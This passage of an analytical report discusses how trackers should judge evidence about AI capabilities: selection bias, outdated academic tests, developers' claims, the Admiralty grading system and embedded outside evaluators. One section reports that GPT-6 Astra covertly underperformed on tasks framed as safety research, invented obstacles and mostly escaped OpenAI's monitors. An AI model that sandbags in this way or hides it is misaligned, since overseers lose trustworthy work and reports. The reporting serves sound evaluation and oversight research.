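Requiring proofs in Lean also lowers scores, because a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while formalising it. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to build up a deep result missing from Lean's standard library, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains.

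Outside evaluators can also only test the models that developers give them. Developers often have stronger models in-house, and may run them with better software and much more computing power.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed solutions to 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October. The count includes solutions from anyone, with or without AI, but many came from an internal OpenAI model and were released together in October. An analyst who in August took 3% as the limit of what AI could do with these problems would have been badly wrong within two months.

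The 17 solutions don't give a success rate either, because the number of attempts is unknown. Other companies may have spent large sums on the 51 unsolved problems without telling anyone. A useful tracker entry would include both Astra's result, 3% solved in one attempt each at $300, and the combined result for people and AI systems, 25% solved by late October at unknown cost.

### Biases in the other direction

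Selection can also make AI look worse than it is. A paper in which a chatbot fails at something easy may attract more interest than one in which it succeeds as expected. Suppose a system succeeds at 80% of tasks, and researchers publish 10% of the successes and 50% of the failures. By the same formula, the apparent success rate is 44%.

Authors also publish the failures of particular models as findings about "AI". In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems the same ten problems. The system built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, made major errors in every answer. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and ProofCouncil, a more elaborate system built on Astra, solved nine. A researcher who had tested only the Kimi system could have written that AI had failed all ten problems, and every figure would have been correct. Likewise,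 if Epoch AI had run its benchmark without Astra, its headline result would have been that AI solved none of the 68 problems. A tracker should replace "AI" in such findings with the model's name, its release date and the budget.

Prompts can have the same effect. Barreto and his friend Liam Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they wrote prompts that made the problem seem easier than it was. A tester who described each problem as unsolved might have recorded repeated failures and attributed them to weak mathematical ability.

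FrontierMath Erdős has a less obvious bias against AI. Because every problem had to be open in August 2026, Bloom could not include any that AI had already solved. He estimates that AI had solved three to five problems of similar quality, including the unit distance conjecture. If he had drawn up the list a year earlier and included them, AI systems would together have solved 7% to 10% of it by the time of Astra's first run, instead of 3%. Any test made from tasks that AI has not yet managed will underestimate its ability across the whole field.

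Analysts add their own bias when they look for evidence where they expect to find it. Most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which Quanta Magazine describes as more accessible to language models than other areas of mathematics. Someone who follows AI mathematics mainly through these problems will probably overestimate what AI can do in other areas, such as geometry. An analyst who expects AI to disappoint can make the opposite mistake by reading mostly about its errors. Both will keep finding evidence that fits their expectations.

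### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to publish a fixed list of tasks before the test and promise to report every result. First Proof makes cheating harder by using problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but never published. In the October round, thirty experts graded anonymised answers, and systems lost points for wrong answers, so leaving a problem blank was better than guessing. Developers can use such lists too. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at all ten problems in the first round, which is far more informative than a selection of its best proofs.

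A list of ten is short, however, so a score of nine is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Longer lists take more work to grade unless a computer can check the answers, and every list reflects the taste of whoever wrote it. Seven of Bloom's 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which every pair has a different sum, so one new idea could conceivably solve all seven and raise a model's score by about ten percentage points.

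Lists of problems also become less useful over time, because later models may learn published solutions in training. Epoch AI plans to leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair but leaves a shorter and probably harder list.

Logs of every attempt let outsiders calculate success rates and see how much a human helped. First Proof publishes all the AI answers along with the referees' reports, costs and system logs. OpenAI's October release included prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of its results. Companies may have commercial reasons to keep the rest private. Even with a full log, the success rate depends on what counts as an attempt, since a team can restart a failing run five times and count them all as one attempt.

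A tester who registers a trial in advance publicly files the tasks, model, budget and scoring rule before starting. Registration doesn't force anyone to publish a bad result, but it lets readers see that a result is missing. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason. Suppose testers register 20 trials of a model and later report 12 successes and 3 failures. The published success rate is 80%, but the rate for all 20 trials could be anywhere from 60%, if the missing five all failed, to 85%, if they all succeeded. Without the register, readers wouldn't know that those five trials existed. A tester can still hide failures by trying everything privately first and registering only what worked.

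The last remedy is to search for contrary evidence, which trackers can do without anyone's cooperation. For each reported success, they should look for failures on the same task, corrections and earlier solutions. The correction to Barreto's Christmas proof appeared on the same website within hours, and the public history of OpenAI's October release listed three withdrawn proofs by 10 October. It also helps to search for the task itself, without words such as "solves" or "breakthrough" that would exclude reports of failure.

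This kind of search works well for correcting individual results, but much less well for correcting success rates. In the example at the start of this section, a perfect search would find all 98 published failures and still leave the apparent rate at 58%, because nobody wrote up the other 9,752. The tracker can ask the developer how many attempts it made, and should record a refusal to answer next to the result.

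## The age of evidence: outdated tests and overvalued news

Researchers publish some failures, but by the time a tracker reads about one, the model that failed may be two years old. Even if the result is accurate, it may be a poor guide to what today's best models can do. Trackers can also give last week's announcement more weight than it will deserve once others have checked it.

### *Frontier Lag*

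Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far academic tests of AI trail the best models. They searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" or "Claude", and found 112,303 candidates. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on an applied task and gave a numerical result. The audit concentrated on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

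A paper's gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the score of the best model publicly available on the day of the test minus the score of the best model in the paper. About one paper in six had a gap of zero, meaning that the researchers tested the strongest model anyone could get. The median gap among the 12,668 papers with a usable score was 10.45 points. That is almost a full generation of models, since successive major versions in the same family are about 12 points apart. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year.

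In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. At that rate, a gap of 10.45 points represents about nine months of progress. Models without reasoning, which set the earlier records, had improved by only about 6 points a year, so in 2023 the same gap represented closer to 21 months of progress.

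Some of the growth in the gap may come from faster progress at AI companies, which would widen it even if researchers were no slower than before. If researchers had always tested models nine months behind the frontier, the gap would have been about 4.5 points at the earlier pace of progress and 10.5 at the later one.

### The effect of missing test dates

Of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could check for a test date, only 18.4% gave one. For the rest, they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The usual gap between submission and publication is roughly 180 days.

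The assumed test date matters because the best available model improves over time. For example, a paper published on 1 March 2026 might have tested GPT-4o, the most common main model in papers from that time, which scores about 129. If the test took place on the day of publication, the best available model was GPT-5.3 Codex, at 156, and the gap is 27 points. If it took place 180 days earlier, the best model was GPT-5, at 150, and the gap is 21 points. If it took place a year before publication, the best model was o1, at 143, and the gap is 14 points.

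Across the whole collection, the median gap rises to 14.84 points with an assumed delay of zero days and falls to 3.83 with an assumed delay of 365 days. For the 746 papers that state a test date and test a model with an ECI score, the median is 3.52 points, or about three months at the current pace. The headline figure of nine months therefore depends heavily on dates that the researchers had to assume.

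The three-month figure may not be right for papers that don't state a date. Few papers do, with 28% in medicine but only 5% in coding, and researchers careful enough to record the date may also be more careful about choosing a model. Under every assumed delay, however, the median paper tested a model behind the frontier.

Vague model names cause a similar problem. In 1,897 of the papers with a usable score, the main model was named only as "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many different models. Gringras and Salahshoor counted these as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early and weak model. If they instead assume that everyone who wrote "ChatGPT" used the best model it offered at the time, the median gap for all papers falls to 2.21 points. That assumption is probably too generous. They found 75 papers with tests run after GPT-4o's release whose abstracts named only ChatGPT but whose full text was more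 specific, and 46 of these had used a model older than GPT-4o.

A tracker can avoid some of this uncertainty. The audit was about whether researchers used a current model when they ran the test, but a tracker usually wants to know how far that model is behind the best one now. That gap depends on the model's version rather than the test date. GPT-4o scores 33 points less than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, whether researchers tested GPT-4o in 2024 or last spring. The test date becomes essential when a paper gives only a product name, because it may be the only clue to the version.

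### Conclusions about "AI"

An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts (plausible range 47% to 58%) drew conclusions about AI or language models in general rather than about the models tested. The two researchers coded a sample of papers themselves to correct this estimate for the extraction model's mistakes. Many papers also omit the model's settings. Of 524 full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. In the abstracts, which are all that many readers read, the figure was 2.2%.

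As a result, a test of GPT-4o mini with no tools and a single simple prompt can reach a policymaker as "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", even if each person who repeats the finding summarises the previous source fairly. A tracker who reads only abstracts cannot recover the missing details, which are often absent from the full paper too.

Gringras and Salahshoor note that none of this shows the papers' conclusions are wrong. They did not rerun any of the tests, and a current model might still fail them. They also checked whether papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones, and found no clear difference. A tracker therefore has no good reason to assume, without checking, that a negative result came from an old model.

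### Medical research

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, used a simpler measure, the time between the release of the newest model a study names and the study's publication. They collected 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026 from the medical database PubMed and could calculate the delay for about half. The average delay rose from four months at the start of the period to eighteen months at the end.

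Some increase was inevitable, because ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023 and a model with no new versions keeps getting older. If researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average delay would have reached almost 33 months. They switched to newer models, but this offset only 56% of the ageing. Because the delay is measured in months rather than ECI points, faster progress at the frontier cannot by itself explain the increase, as it might in *Frontier Lag*.

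Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies, tested the oldest models. The median trial evaluated a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that the gap comes mainly from the choice of model rather than the slowness of trials. Among the trials, 62% tested a model family that its developer no longer updated, compared with 16% of the preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other research.

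Slow research may still explain a good part of the difference, despite this argument. The method treats each study as having used the newest version of its model family available at publication. A two-year trial that began with the original GPT-4 in 2023 therefore counts as having used a later version, which hides the delay. A slow trial of GPT-3.5 counts as a study of a discontinued family, even if GPT-3.5 was new when the trial began. The comparison among current families also includes only 22 trials.

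A tracker who always ranks randomised trials above preprints will fill the record with results about older models. Trials are still the best evidence of whether a particular system helped doctors or patients, but a careful preprint about a model from last month may be more useful for judging what frontier models can do.

Trials may also be harder to connect to a specific model. Half of them gave a version, access date or similar detail, compared with 83% of studies that compared models with each other. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that half of the randomised evidence cannot be traced to a particular version, but they searched only titles and abstracts, so the tracker should check the full report before concluding that a trial doesn't identify its model version.

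### Old successes and old failures

Failures usually become outdated faster than successes. If a model genuinely completed a task in 2024, that success remains a lower bound on what is possible, and AI can normally still do the task because later models are mostly better. A failure in 2024 shows only that one model, with one set of tools and prompts, did not complete the task, and it becomes less informative as models improve.

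Suppose a team gave GPT-4.5 two programming jobs in March 2025, with ten attempts at each. The model completed the first job three times and the second not at all. A tracker returns to these results at the end of April 2026, just after the release of GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 24 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the ECI, a gap of about two generations.

The entry for the first job needs little revision, because AI can do the job and newer models probably succeed more often than three times in ten. The second entry was weaker from the start, because ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. If each new generation can do 40% of the jobs the previous one failed, the chance that the best model still fails the second job after two generations is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The second entry should now read "GPT-4.5 failed in March 2025, no newer test", and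 the tracker should stop citing it as a current limit.

The 40% is invented, and a constant share is probably too simple, because the jobs left after one generation tend to be harder. If the second generation can do only 20% of them, the chance of continued failure is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. Either way, the old failure is no longer enough to conclude that current systems can't do the job.

There are exceptions on both sides. An AI agent that broke into a program in 2025 may fail today because the program's owner has fixed the flaw. A success can also stop counting as evidence if someone shows that the model had seen the answers in training. Some old failures still matter because the models that failed are still in use. A hospital that uses the model from a two-year-old study should take that study's warnings seriously, however good the newest models are.

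### When the newest study is the weaker one

METR's experiment that found a 19% slowdown among experienced programmers used AI tools from February to June 2025. The result is now much weaker evidence about current tools, and METR began a second experiment in August 2025 to replace it. METR (2026) reported in February that ten programmers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI, while 47 new participants took 4% less.

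A tracker that always used the latest study would have replaced a 19% slowdown with an 18% speed-up. But METR called the new data unreliable. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without it, which probably removed the tasks on which AI helped most. The data for the ten returning programmers were also compatible with anything from a 38% reduction in task time with AI to a 9% increase.

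METR concluded that AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but its data were very weak evidence of how much more. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) warned of posts that nonetheless presented METR's update as new research showing an 18% productivity boost. A good entry would keep the 2025 result with its date and leave the size of the current effect open.

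### First reports and corrections

A first report can become more impressive each time someone repeats it. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how this happened in October 2025 with ten Erdős problems whose solutions GPT-5 had found in the literature. An early post joked that the model had "solved" problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years before. Then OpenAI's Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, turned this into "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

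Bloom, whose website lists the problems, called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025), and Weil deleted the post. A tracker who had recorded Weil's version would then have had to find every conclusion that relied on it. They could have avoided the error, without needing Bloom's correction, by following the claim back to the first post.

The correction also became news. According to *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026), rivals including Yann LeCun and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, mocked OpenAI. Deleting the false success should have returned the record to where it stood before the first post. The correction was not evidence that AI could not do original mathematics, because the episode included no failed attempt at a proof. Seven months later, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

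### Records and vivid events

New benchmark records attract attention even when they mean little. Claude Fable 5 set an ECI record of 162.5 in June 2026, less than a point above GPT-5.5 Pro, which had come out in April. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the two models largely overlap (159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro), so GPT-5.5 Pro may be the more capable model. Even if the difference is real, it equals less than three weeks of progress at 14 points a year.

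A short period without records is equally easy to overinterpret. None of the models that Epoch AI lists between then and mid-August beat Claude Fable 5, but such a gap does not necessarily mean that progress has slowed. In early 2025, o1's record lasted 15 weeks, and scores continued to rise afterwards.

Incidents can distort judgement more than benchmark scores because they are easier to picture. After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, anyone writing an assessment in August would have had it in mind. If serious breaches happen at random, twice a year on average, most months have none. An analyst who judges from the latest month alone will then usually estimate zero a year and occasionally twelve. The breach deserves immediate investigation, but an estimate of how often breaches happen should be based on a much longer period.

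### Cut-off dates and waiting periods

A cut-off date lets the writers of an assessment stop adding new items and check the ones they have. It also lets readers see which models came too late to be covered. But the items found last have had the least time to be corrected. A simple improvement is to set two dates. The writers stop adding new results after the first but accept corrections until the second, perhaps a month later. Shorter publications such as the Key Updates can cover whatever arrives afterwards.

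A waiting period applies the same idea to single items. Suppose 20 of every 100 striking first reports are wrong, and critics expose three quarters of the wrong ones within two weeks. Of the 85 reports that remain, five are wrong, so the error rate has fallen from 20% to about 6%. If critics expose three quarters of those five in the next two weeks, they remove only about four more errors, so most of the benefit comes early.

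Waiting helps only if somebody can check the claim. Bloom could check Weil's claim because the problems and the earlier solutions were public. If a company describes a result from an internal model but publishes neither the output nor the method, two weeks without a rebuttal add very little confidence. Waiting is also a bad policy for urgent warnings, such as evidence that a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

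A tracker's maintainers can record such an item immediately as a provisional entry, without treating it as settled. The entry should include what would confirm the claim and a date for checking it again. For Weil's post, it could have read "ten problems reportedly solved, proofs not yet compared with the literature". If nobody has confirmed the claim by that date, the maintainers can extend the deadline or remove the entry, but should not let it become permanent by default. Provisional entries take more work than a waiting period, and readers may ignore the label, so they make most sense for claims that would change a decision if true.

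Trackers can also check how much their conclusions depend on recent news. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated their trends with and without the newest quarter, because databases take time to list the latest papers. A tracker could do the same with the last month's evidence. If leaving out one July incident changes its overall view of AI's hacking ability, the tracker should tell readers.

### Rechecks and records

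None of these measures keeps old failures from misleading people. To prevent that, a tracker needs scheduled rechecks, and it makes sense to base them on progress as well as the calendar. At 14 points a year, the frontier advances by one generation (12 points) in about ten months, so a failure that nobody has retested for that long should no longer count as a current limit. Important failures need a recheck after every major release because models can overcome an apparent limit within about two months, as happened with FrontierMath Erdős.

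Rechecking takes much less work if the original researchers prepare for it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues published code that repeats their whole search and analysis. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028 to see whether the gap has continued to grow. To recheck a single test, a tracker needs the tasks, the scoring rules and enough detail to run a new model under the same conditions.

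This is why every entry should include the test date, the exact model version and the settings. An entry like "AI fails at tax questions" is almost useless a year later. If it instead reads "GPT-4o, August 2024 version, tested in May 2025 without tools, answered 12 of 50 tax questions correctly", anyone can look up how much the best models have improved since then and decide whether to retest.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for researchers, VERSIO-AI, which covers these details and others such as the prompts, the number of runs and the reason for choosing a cheaper model. They want journals to reject papers that omit the most important items, and estimate that reporting these would take about two sentences. However, their paper lists those items as the model version, the reasoning setting and whether the authors claim to be testing the frontier, while the checklist's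 full specification lists the version and the test date. Trackers should record all four, because a missing test date made the difference between nine months and three in the audit.

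## Judging claims made by AI developers

A tracker can record the date, model version and settings of a test if whoever ran it published them. For many of the most important claims, only employees of the company that built the model could have run the test. They may know months before anyone else that something has changed. Their employer also sells the model, competes for investors and staff, and has to deal with regulators.

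### The cases for and against believing developers

Developers' claims deserve serious consideration because developers have evidence that nobody else has. They can watch a model change throughout its training, run it with more computing power than most outsiders can afford, and read logs of how customers use it. Anyone who dismissed the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 because the news came from OpenAI was wrong. A company also takes risks by making false claims. Employees may contradict them, customers will test the model once it is on sale, and California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

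Developers can give a misleading picture without lying, because they choose which tests to run, which results to publish and how to word them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. Developers' reporting on social impacts such as bias, privacy and environmental harm was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and the environment was declining. Interviews with developers indicated that they gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped to sell a product or satisfied a legal requirement.

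The same study gives a good reason not to ignore developers. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but only the companies can say with authority where their training data came from or what a model cost to build. The study left out joint evaluations on subjects such as biosecurity, so it provides little evidence of how fully companies report dangerous capabilities.

Companies can gain from understating their models' capabilities as well as from overstating them. A powerful model attracts customers and investors, and a warning that it is dangerously powerful may attract them too. But if a company says its model falls short of a danger threshold, it may avoid expensive safeguards, a delay or a new law. It may also say less than it knows to keep information from competitors. An analyst who marks down every developer claim by the same amount will therefore correct some in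 the wrong direction.

### The Admiralty system

Intelligence analysts have long dealt with informants who know a great deal and have motives of their own. Under the Admiralty system, which NATO also uses, they give each report a letter for its source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
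| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

F and 6 mean that the analyst has no basis for a judgement, as with a new informant, so they are not the worst grades. The letter reflects the source's past record and access, while the number reflects how well the information fits with everything else the analyst knows. A usually reliable source can pass on a mistake (B5), and an unreliable one can provide a document that others confirm (E1). The number adds no information if analysts let the letter decide it, for example by giving every OpenAI claim a 2 because OpenAI has a B.

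A company's letter grade should also depend on the subject of the claim. A developer might deserve a B for benchmark scores on released models, which customers can check, and a D for promises about its own future conduct.

For example, Anthropic wrote in a public risk report in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". That is two claims, that the speed-up is large and that it is less than twofold. Only Anthropic had the data, and it had reasons to overstate the speed-up and reasons to understate it, since a high figure would impress investors but alarm regulators. A tracker could reasonably have graded the source C and both claims 3.

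METR then read a private version of the same report. Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private one, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed a low catastrophic risk, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

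After METR's review, the claim of a large speed-up should get a 2 rather than a 1, because METR relied on Anthropic's own data, and an error there would mislead both organisations. The claim that the factor was below two should stay at 3, since nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.03. The tracker's entry would therefore read C2 for the speed-up and C3 for the limit.

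### Questions to ask about a claim

A developer's claim can be checked only if it is specific enough to turn out false. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. One exception came in September 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Two months later OpenAI announced its first agreements, and one of the evaluators, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, said its access was not comparable to an employee's. A promise of "meaningful transparency" would have been too vague to check in this way.

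Specific claims can become vague when others repeat them. In a second study, published in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with the statement that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago. This omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, changes the period of comparison and leaves out the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and its estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

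The next question is who could check the claim, and what they would need from the company. A proof can be checked on its own, but checking a benchmark score requires the model, the prompts and the settings. Some claims depend on records that only the developer has, including much of Anthropic's account of a cyber-espionage campaign that used its model Claude.

It also matters whether the company disclosed its failures and the weak points in its evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected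 the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field also supported it.

A tracker should therefore record the conclusion as supported, citing METR's tests and leaving out the survey. Readers cannot fully repeat METR's reasoning either, because the reviewers drew on private material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists this material, including five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

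A statement that harms the speaker is usually more believable than one that helps. Its weight as evidence depends on how much more likely the company would be to make it if it were true than if it were false (the likelihood ratio). But a company has several interests, so an apparent admission can also help it. OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out GPT-5 helping someone to build a biological weapon justified expensive safeguards and also advertised a capable model. An admission carries more weight if the company could have kept quiet, gave figures, and described a fault that no customer would want.

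### *Evaluation Cards*

Most benchmark scores would be easier to judge if more than one organisation reported them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from either the developer or outsiders, but not both.

Most of the 98.2% of scores that came from a single party came from an outsider rather than the developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of pairs on benchmarks for AI agents, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The result for agents is the most worrying because elicitation can change an agent's score a great deal.

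For 180 pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, the team also checked whether each report included basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. On average, developers reported 0.0% of these settings and outsiders reported 16.6%.

Neither figure measures accuracy, because a developer can publish a correct score without stating the temperature, and an outsider who lists every setting can still make a mistake in the marking. Outsiders filled in more fields than developers did, but still left about five in six empty. The 180 pairs are less than half a percent of the total and probably not typical, because a benchmark that both sides use is likely to be popular. Some fields may be blank because the database's software did not convert the document in which a developer described the settings.

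The scores themselves are not much more help in deciding who is right. The database has 181 groups of results in which several organisations reported the same measure for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than 5%. The organisations may have used different prompts or tools, so each score could be correct for its own settings. Chance can also produce such differences, and the team's threshold does not account for it. If a model's true success rate is 80%, and two testers each give it a different random sample of 200 questions, their scores will differ by more than five percentage points about one time in five.

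Finding out whether developers exaggerate would require repeating a random sample of their tests with the original settings and comparing the scores. The 0.0% figure matters mainly because it shows how rarely the public record would allow this.

### Five claims from autumn 2026

Some claims can be judged with very little trust in the company making them. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Sophie Huiberts (November 2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the conjecture one of the two big open problems in optimisation. On 4 December OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which GeekRadar (December 2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.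 An internal model constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

The Hirsch disproof and the main result on the Poincaré conjecture both passed the proof checker Lean. They deserve a grade of 1, whatever letter grade OpenAI has, because Lean would have rejected a faulty step from anyone. Lean does not check the rest of an announcement, such as what the work cost or how much people helped, so those details need a separate grade.

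Anthropic's claim about elliptic curves was nearly as easy to check. Widely used American cryptography standards contain "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation, and some people suspected that the agency had chosen them to create a secret weakness. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that an internal model had taken less than half an hour to work out that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock.

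This explanation was hard to find but is easy to test, because anyone can run the generator from the stated starting point and check whether it produces the same numbers. The seeds are 160 bits long, so a wrong explanation would almost certainly not match them by chance. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026), and the origin of the seeds now deserves a 1. Running the generator again cannot test the half hour, which is a claim about how the model worked.

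Claims about large numbers of results are harder to grade. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) covers a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. The firm counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to software maintainers, so only 4% of the total had a fix.

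VulnCheck's count is a fair rebuttal to anyone who treats every discovered flaw as fixed. It does not show that the other 4,866 reports are wrong, because maintainers may not have had time to deal with them. Anthropic has found about 2,650 real flaws if half of the unfixed reports are valid, and about 4,600 if nine in ten are. Outside experts could narrow this range by examining a random sample of 100 unfixed reports. A tracker should list reported, confirmed and fixed flaws separately. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the ledger, since VulnCheck could not have made its count without it.

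OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) is unusual because it reports findings that reflect badly on the company. OpenAI staff had seen the company's model GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. In matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as capabilities research, but only about 10% when the company described it as safety research. Astra did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

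This report does well on most of the questions above. It gives figures, compares Astra with an older model that showed essentially no gap, and admits that OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Few customers want a model that secretly does poor work, so publishing the finding carried a commercial risk. OpenAI may have hoped to gain a reputation for candour, and it presented the behaviour slightly more favourably by linking it to the model's ethical doubts. Even so, the finding merits at least a 2. The absence of similar reports from other developers does not show that their models are more honest, because those developers may not have looked. Trackers that mark a company down whenever it publishes a fault give every company a reason to stop looking.

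### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Independent evaluators used to test mostly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the breach at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Outsiders cannot see these procedures by querying the finished model.

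Anthropic and OpenAI both began embedding outside evaluators in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Сизов (2026) reports the terms for the six researchers in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, announcing work with four organisations. Details of their work come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes OpenAI's plans for each group in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

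| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk teams; staff may talk to it as they would to colleagues | Its own assessments; Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
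| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning, and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | A report under its own editorial control, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

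Of the five groups at Anthropic, METR has the widest access and the strongest right to publish. OpenAI's arrangements are narrower, and critics told NPR that they fall far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four groups at OpenAI seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff.

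Under its agreement, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so that readers at least know there is a gap. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined.

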